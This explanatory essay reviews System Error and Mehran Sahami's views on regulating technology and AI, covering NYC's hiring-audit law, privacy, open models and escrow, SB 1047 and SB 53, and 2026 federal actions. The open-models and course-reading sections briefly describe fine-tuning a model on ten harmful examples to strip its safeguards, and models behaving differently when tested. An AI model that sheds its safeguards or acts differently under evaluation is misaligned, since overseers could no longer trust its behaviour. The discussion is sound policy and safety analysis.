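| Self-regulation | Vendors write a code of conduct and enforce it themselves |
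| Private litigation | Rejected applicants sue for discrimination |
| Disclosure | Employers tell applicants that software will score them |
| Registration or licensing | Only approved vendors may sell the software |
| Tax | The state makes each use more expensive |
| Auditing | An independent inspector tests the software for bias |
| Premarket approval | A regulator tests the software before it goes on sale |
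| Ban | No employer may use it |

The lecture includes a slide on whether "self-regulation" is an oxymoron. Students have to define the problem and gather evidence before they compare tools. The lecture also distinguishes between measuring a technology's harms and deciding which ones to accept. Experts can do much of the measuring, but the authors want the public to make that decision.

Reich's list of remedies begins with antitrust action, which uses competition law against companies that abuse their market power. It wouldn't determine what Facebook allows, but it could give users alternatives, especially if a law also let them take their data to a rival service, as the book proposes. Sahami opposes breaking the companies up. He told the Computer History Museum audience that splitting Facebook would leave misinformation to smaller firms less able to deal with it, and that scrutiny alone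 can change a company's conduct, as an antitrust suit once did at Microsoft. His first point is open to doubt, because smaller firms would also spread misinformation to fewer people.

American courts have so far not ordered break-ups either. In 2024 a federal judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, but in September 2025 he declined to make it sell its Chrome browser and ordered it to share some search data with competitors. Two months later another judge rejected the government's case against Meta, finding that the company faced real competition from TikTok and YouTube.

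A **federal privacy law** would give people enforceable rights over the data companies hold about them. The authors would model it on Europe's General Data Protection Regulation and California's Consumer Privacy Act. Weinstein told NPR in *New Book Answers The Questions* that Americans already have such protection for their health and school records. In 2021, Sahami thought the parties could agree on privacy despite the divisions in Washington. Comprehensive bills in 2022 and 2024 had support from both parties, but neither reached a vote of the full House or Senate. In September 2026, the New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* still described states and cities as working out their own approaches to AI without broad national legislation, with much of the states' attention on consumer privacy.

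Reich also wants **tax rules** that favour keeping workers over buying machines to replace them. An American employer who pays a worker $50,000 owes another $3,825 in payroll tax, but owes none on a $50,000 machine. Firms used to have to spread the deduction for a machine over several years, which put machines at a disadvantage because wages could be deducted at once. In July 2025, Congress moved in the opposite direction from Reich's proposal by permanently letting firms deduct the full cost of most equipment immediately. But reversing this would also raise the cost of tools that help workers without replacing them.

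### What happened when New York required audits

*System Error* also calls for algorithmic audits, in which people independent of a system's maker inspect it for errors or unfair treatment. Sahami's usual example is a program that Amazon built to screen résumés. Amazon's staff found that it marked down résumés containing words such as "women's", tried to fix it, failed, and scrapped it. Sahami asks how many such programs are in use at companies that never checked. He also wants people to have a meaningful way to challenge an algorithm's decision.

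New York City has tried something close to this with Local Law 144, enacted in 2021 and enforced since 2023, which covers automated tools for hiring and promotion. An employer who uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it every year for bias by race and sex, and must publish a summary of the results and notify applicants. The main measure is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. If a tool passes 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a lower ratio and still comply. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules also leave the auditor to work out how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

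In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024) tested the law from a job seeker's position by having 155 students search the websites of 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13, each under 5% of the total. The rest did not necessarily break the law, because it applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer without a report may use no such tool, may have decided that the law doesn't cover it, or may be ignoring the law. Outsiders can't tell which, a situation the study calls "null compliance."

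In December 2025 the state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit that also criticized the city department that enforces the law. The audit called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Among 32 companies, the department had found one case of possible non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff found 17, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance guide. The comptroller's newsletter, reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), explains that the department had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit. In those cases applicants often didn't know about the software, so they couldn't complain about it.

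The department has promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. In *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), WilmerHale told clients in November to expect more aggressive enforcement from the department as a whole, which has a new commissioner and more money and staff. Reich wanted audits above all inside public institutions, where the city also has work to do. City & State (2026) reported in August that another comptroller's review found the city relying on its agencies to report their own AI tools.

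New York's experience supports the authors' case for independent inspection, since outsiders found far more than the responsible department did. It also shows that a law achieves little if companies can decide whether it applies to them. If employers had to list all their hiring tools in a public register, even those they consider exempt, inspectors could at least tell whether an employer's silence was lawful.

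### Professional norms

Because laws arrive late, the authors also want companies to consider ethics while they design a product. Sahami says this starts with being willing to abandon a technology if prototypes reveal harms that nobody can fix. Reich thinks appointing a chief ethics officer is a mistake because it lets everyone else treat ethics as somebody else's job. Weinstein compares the change he wants to the sense of responsibility that doctors developed over generations.

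Doctors can also lose their licences, but software engineers don't need one in most circumstances. In 1999 a panel of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional body for computing, considered licensing them. Most of the panel opposed it, partly because the field changes too fast for anyone to define what a competent engineer must know. The ACM has a code of ethics, but the worst penalty for breaking it is expulsion, and Reich and Sahami ask their students whether that threatens them at all. The lecture also covers legal liability. The Windows 11 licence rules out most claims for damages, and one question on the slides is why people accept this from a software company when they wouldn't accept it from a surgeon. Liability has an advantage over a code of ethics because it makes carelessness expensive even for people who don't care about the code.

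### Should governments regulate speech?

The Free Beacon reviewer objects mainly to the book's proposals on online speech. He quotes its calls for "dedicated anti-trolling laws" against mob attacks on journalists and for "reducing virality" when posts fail a platform's fact-check. He argues that the government should not police free expression outside strict limits, and that the authors would merely replace Silicon Valley's experts with bureaucrats.

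Sahami and his co-authors do not appear to have answered the review. The closest thing to a reply is Reich's point, which Sahami relayed to College Board, that even if Zuckerberg were an expert on free speech, the United States doesn't let one person decide who may speak. This is as much a reason to limit a government's power as to limit Zuckerberg's.

The objection is strong against the anti-trolling laws, because officials would have to decide which criticism of a journalist amounts to a mob attack. It is weaker against slowing the spread of a post, which is government policing only if a law requires it. The Supreme Court has since made such laws harder to pass. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the majority reasoned that a platform's selection of posts for its feed is protected expression, and that a state may not override it to create a better balance of views. In the United States, democratic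 institutions have therefore settled part of this conflict by leaving much of the decision to the companies. The case in *System Error* is stronger for remedies such as privacy rights and data portability, which reduce a platform's power without asking officials to judge what people write.

### Can legislatures do the job?

Even sympathetic reviewers doubted that the remedies would be carried out. Frank Rose, in *After the Disruption* (The Wall Street Journal, 2021), praised the diagnosis but found most of the fixes "so high-minded and general that you have to wonder whether they'll work", and thought most politicians understood too little about technology. The journalist Kara Swisher, in *What went wrong with Big Tech*, complained that the book had only one short chapter on solutions and that it read like a checklist.

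Weinstein largely accepts the criticism of politicians. He describes a race between disruption and democracy in which government usually starts late, and he says Washington left technology almost unregulated for 25 years. But he regards the lack of expertise as a choice that voters and politicians can reverse. From 1972 Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment, which produced about 750 reports and other documents on the likely effects of new technologies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. Congress stopped funding it in 1995. *System Error* favours reviving such an institution so that legislators depend less on experts supplied by lobbyists. Weinstein also suggests trying out rules in states and cities first. This was slow in the case of Local Law 144, which went four years without a serious review, but the review found the fault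 before most of the country had copied the law.

Better advice won't help if companies can win the vote anyway. After California reclassified many gig workers as employees, Uber, Lyft and other companies spent roughly $200 million on Proposition 22, a ballot measure to exempt their drivers, and voters passed it in 2020. This is awkward for Sahami and his coauthors, because a public vote is one of the most democratic procedures available. They could say that such spending undermines equal participation, but then campaign finance reform should be one of their main remedies.

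In *Can Big Tech Serve Democracy?* (2021), Henry Farrell and Weyl call the book's reforms "uniformly thoughtful" but practically impossible to carry out under current conditions. They suggest this may be why the book concentrates on improving how government works rather than on the deeper problems of American democracy. They think reformers who keep technology policy apart from political conflict will probably fail. Their example is Taiwan, where reform followed a political fight. Students occupied the legislature for 24 days in 2014 over a trade deal with China, and the government gave way. It later brought in Audrey Tang, a programmer who had helped the protesters and who went on to build online platforms where citizens look for common ground on disputed policies. As Farrell and Weyl recognize, the threat from China gave Taiwan an unusual motive. The platforms' results also don't bind legislators.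 Sahami had hoped for a gentler route, in which easy agreements on matters like privacy would show that democracy could handle harder ones. The privacy bills have since failed, which favours Farrell and Weyl's view.

None of this would give users abroad a vote. The United States has about 340 million people, so more than 2.6 billion of Facebook's three billion users live elsewhere. Marietje Schaake, who moderated the Computer History Museum event, raised the harm that hate speech on American platforms does in more fragile countries. Weinstein answered that the United States should work with allies who value justice, equality and privacy. That could help Europeans, who already have their own regulators. It offers much less to people in Myanmar, who have no say over the rules that the United States and its allies write. Farrell and Weyl recall that Facebook and similar platforms enabled the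 persecution of the Rohingya minority there.

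## Sahami's views on artificial intelligence and how to regulate it

*System Error* came out more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the sources for Sahami's views on generative AI are his later statements. The most detailed is probably *Mehran Sahami on AI and safeguarding society*, a Stanford University interview from February 2024.

In it he holds people responsible for whatever AI does to the labour market. "AI by itself is not going to cause anything," he said. If a company replaces its support staff with a chatbot, its managers chose to do so. This is a good answer to anyone who talks about job losses as if nobody decided on them, but a manager whose competitors have all automated has little choice. Sahami therefore went on to ask what society as a whole could put in place "so we don't get big shocks to the system". The article mentions retraining and education.

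The speed of job losses affects how many workers are dismissed. In an occupation with 100,000 workers who each stay for 40 years, about 2,500 retire every year, so the occupation could halve in twenty years without dismissals. If it halved in two years, retirement would account for only 5,000 of the 50,000 lost jobs, and employers would have to dismiss 45,000 people. The slower decline would still hurt young people, because it avoids dismissals only if employers stop hiring them.

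Sahami also worried about who would benefit from AI. He was excited about its use for tutoring, coaching and even therapy, but such services are expensive to build, and the people who need them most may not be able to pay. He thought AI could "level the playing field" only if somebody deliberately allocated resources to doing so.

Sahami welcomed President Biden's executive order of October 2023 as a sign that the government wanted to act, but he doubted that either government or industry had enough people with the right skills to carry it out. Without deep technical expertise, he said, a well-intentioned policy may not fit the way the technology works. This is consistent with the book's view that experts should measure harms while the public decides which to accept, though that arrangement is difficult because many of the experts work for the technology companies.

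He was also asked about OpenAI, whose board had dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and taken him back within days. Altman is a former student of Sahami's. Sahami said the affair drew attention to "the fragility of some of the governance structures". OpenAI's non-profit board had the legal power to put the company's mission ahead of profit, but when it dismissed Altman, nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft. Sahami said only that such tensions would recur and that debating them was healthy. He did not use the affair as evidence that companies can't restrain themselves.

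Sahami called democracy "the best tool we have" for bringing the public's differing values into decisions about AI. He did not say which institution should decide or what it should require.

### The comparison with atomic physicists

In the first lecture of CS 182, Sahami shows a photograph of the mushroom cloud over Nagasaki. He told the interviewer that physicists unleashed a physical power, and that computer scientists now have an informational one that is "just as, if not more powerful", because information affects how people make decisions. In their 2026 slides, Reich and Sahami more cautiously attribute the comparison to "some". They add that after the Manhattan Project many physicists recognized the broader impact of their work, and some became peace activists. They conclude that more technology is not a complete solution in either case.

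The comparison is most useful for showing when technical people have influence. In July 1945 Leo Szilard and about seventy colleagues petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan without first offering terms of surrender, but it never reached him. After the war, physicists campaigned in public and helped persuade Congress to put atomic energy under a civilian commission. They achieved more as citizens with expertise than they had as employees, which supports Sahami's wish to have such people take part when governments write the rules.

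The comparison with nuclear weapons works less well as a guide to what the rules should be. The US government owned the bomb and the factories that made it, whereas private companies build the leading AI systems and sell access to millions of customers. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which inspectors can count, but a trained model is a file that anyone who has it can copy. Most uses of AI are also harmless or useful, so rules as strict as those for nuclear weapons would block many uses that people want. It's also hard to know what evidence would show that information is the greater power. The bomb killed tens of thousands of people in Nagasaki, while a chatbot's effect on someone's decision is usually hard to separate from many other influences.

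A mushroom cloud may remind students of the fear that AI will escape human control or even cause human extinction. Sahami does not appear to have taken a public position on either. He was talking about jobs when he said that AI won't cause anything by itself, so it would be unfair to read that remark as dismissing these fears.

### Open models and the idea of escrow

The most concrete proposal in the interview concerns open models. The developer of an open model publishes its parameters, the numbers it learns in training, so anyone can download, run and change it. Sahami had raised the subject with Altman, who spoke to one of his classes a week before the dismissal and favoured openness. The interviewer lists the usual arguments for and against. Openness lets outsiders see how a model works and build on it, which may produce new ideas and more competition. It also gives the model to people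 who want to do harm, and some fear it could help bioterrorists.

Sahami suggested a middle course in which companies place models "in escrow for researchers to evaluate" without releasing them to the public. In a house sale, a third party holds the money in escrow until both sides meet their conditions. Sahami didn't work out the details for AI, but a trusted body could hold a copy of the model and let approved researchers test it on that body's computers.

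| | Closed model | Model in escrow | Open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can inspect the parameters | The company | The company and approved researchers | Anyone |
| Who can build on the model freely | The company | The company | Anyone |
| Can the company withdraw it? | Yes | Yes | No, because copies remain |

Access to a model's parameters is useful because its answers can be misleading. Researchers can retrain the model on a few harmful examples to see how easily its safeguards can be removed, or study its internal calculations for signs that it behaves differently when tested. They could also check that the company is selling the same model it deposited.

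Escrow would preserve much of the transparency of an open model but almost none of the competition. A small company that can't afford to train its own model gains nothing when a professor inspects someone else's. The loss of competition matters for Sahami in particular because he worries that the benefits of AI will go to people who already have advantages.

Somebody would also have to choose the researchers. Companies could leave out their critics, and a government might exclude foreigners, though people all over the world use these models. Large models are expensive to run, and researchers who depend on the developer for computing time may hesitate to publish bad news about it. The biggest gap is that escrow doesn't give anyone the power to delay a release, even if a team finds that the model gives useful help with a biological weapon. New York's audits of hiring software had the same weakness.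 Escrow would need the backing of a regulator, or at least a contract that let the holder of the model block its release.

### What students read about frontier AI

The 2026 course covered generative AI in its last two weeks, from 2 to 13 March. According to Reich and Sahami's syllabus, students began with how these systems improve. They read the 2020 paper on scaling laws, which found that a language model's errors in predicting text fall in a regular way as developers add computing power, data and parameters. Later sessions dealt with the effects on workers, the release of models, possible regulation and "ghost work", the often badly paid labour of people who label data for AI companies. The readings on ghost work include a report on Kenyans who did this work for $2 an hour.

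The session on release used GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, so it published a small version first, larger ones over the following months, and the full model in November. Like escrow, this staged release was a middle course between secrecy and openness, but it gave OpenAI time to watch for misuse and ended with the full model available to everyone.

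For the session on regulation, students read *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, which is about how much danger an open model adds beyond what people can already do with closed models or a search engine. A brief by Peter Henderson and colleagues covers fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model. In the research behind it, fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents, removed its safeguards. GPT-3.5 Turbo was a closed model, but customers could fine-tune it through OpenAI's service, so keeping the parameters secret had not removed the risk.

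The unit's policy case was SB 1047, a 2024 California bill. It covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, hire an independent auditor every year and be able to shut a model down. The state could have sued them over catastrophes such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage. Critics objected that nobody can shut down an open model once others have copied it. The legislature then limited the shutdown requirement to copies the developer still controlled, which answered the objection but meant that other copies could keep running.

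SB 1047 and Biden's executive order were both supplementary readings, and neither was in force by March 2026. The bill makes a good exercise because students have to choose between openness and control. Assigning it doesn't show that Sahami supported it, and he does not seem to have said publicly whether he did.

### Programming jobs and access to AI

Sahami's more recent comments are mostly about teaching. In May 2026 he said that banning AI tools from programming courses was not "a good long-term answer", because students will use them anyway and employers expect them to (Kubota, 2026, *Stanford education experts put AI into perspective*). In CS 106A, the introductory course he helps teach, students write an adventure game themselves and then have ChatGPT continue the story. By their final-year project they should be using AI to help write the code, but they need enough basic knowledge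 to make sure the code does the right thing. What they need to know is likely to change as the tools get better at checking their own work.

Sahami is calmer about jobs than his earlier talk of shocks might suggest. Stanford awarded 70 fewer bachelor's degrees in computer science in 2026 than the year before, a drop of almost 14%. He told Bensen (2026), in *Fewer computer science students graduate from Stanford. What comes next?*, that there had always been "natural variation" and that "we've seen these kinds of cycles before". He had already discussed an earlier upswing in EdSurge's *Computer Science Degrees and Technology’s Boom-and-Bust Cycle* (2018), when the number of these degrees awarded in the United States rose from about 39,000 in 2010 to more than 64,000 in 2016.

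He is right to be careful, because one year at one university proves very little. But this cycle may be different. ABC News' *AI boom means everyone wants to dabble in computer science* (2026) reports that hiring of entry-level developers has slowed and that enrolment in computer science is falling nationally. According to Slashdot's *AI Is Hitting Entry-Level Jobs Hardest, Stanford Study Finds*, Stanford economists found in August 2026 that AI seems to be causing significant entry-level job losses among younger workers in some fields, while older workers appear largely unaffected. Companies often cut junior hiring first in an ordinary slump too, so the test will be whether those jobs return when the industry next expands. If they don't, young workers will have been hurt by a change that seemed gradual to people who already had jobs.

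Sahami still worries about access. He told Kubota he was optimistic that AI could give students more personal tutoring, but added, "the pessimist in me says, who gets access to those opportunities?" With his Stanford colleague Chris Piech, he created Code in Place, a free online programming course that has enrolled nearly 100,000 students since 2020, and the two now teach a free course on the probability behind AI. In *Creators of Code in Place champion human connection in two new courses*, Burks (2026) reports a result that complicates Sahami's hopes for AI tutors. Piech said that in randomized trials two years earlier, ten minutes with a human teacher raised the share of students who finished Code in Place by 10 percentage points, while access to a chatbot lowered it by 3. Finishing a course is only a proxy for learning, and chatbots have improved since. Still, giving poorer students a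 chatbot and richer ones a teacher would do little to make education more equal.

### How governments have made AI rules since 2023

Sahami does not seem to have published an opinion on most of what governments have done since his 2024 interview, so the comparison that follows is not his. The decisions are compared by who made them, what expertise those people had, and how much the public could see.

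Biden's executive order required developers of the largest models to give the government the results of their safety tests. Biden issued it without a vote in Congress, but federal agencies did much of the work that followed in public. One agency took public comments on open models and in July 2024 advised the government to monitor them but not restrict them for the time being. Sahami had wondered whether agencies would follow up, and the White House reported that month that they had met their deadlines. The Republican platform had promised to repeal the order, and President Trump did so on his first day in office in January 2025. Anyone who trusts democracy to settle these questions has to accept that elections can reverse the decisions, though a law passed by Congress would have been harder to undo.

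California came closest to the process Sahami described. Its legislature debated SB 1047 in public, amended it and passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. This is a version of the proxy problem. Newsom then turned to a group of experts, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who published a draft report for comment before finishing it. In September 2025 he signed a successor, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, and it protects employees who report safety risks. But the companies write the plans themselves, and SB 53 does not require the yearly independent audit that SB 1047 would have.

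Even when procedures are open, the public may not be able to follow them. State lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026). The bills deal with matters as different as deepfakes and rogue AI systems, and Curl and Rozenshtein complain that the media make the issues hard to understand by calling all the bills "AI legislation".

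The federal government moved the other way in 2026. A June executive order called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees, and the company complied by switching the models off for every customer (Hendrix, 2026, *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*). They came back on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argued in October 2026 that these actions amounted to a licensing system in practice.

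Here a government overruled a company, which *System Error* says governments should be able to do. But it did so without a public hearing or a vote, and The Information reported that in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework. That makes it impossible to judge what expertise went into it. The order was about foreigners but also cut off Americans, which looks like the kind of mismatch between policy and technology that Sahami warned about.

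Sahami and his co-authors have long wanted audits, and the latest step toward them came in December 2026. Reuters reported that month that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed with the White House to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January, so the first auditors may start work before they know which standards to apply. The companies will also choose their own auditors, and because the commitments are voluntary, it's unclear who could make a company fix the problems an auditor finds.
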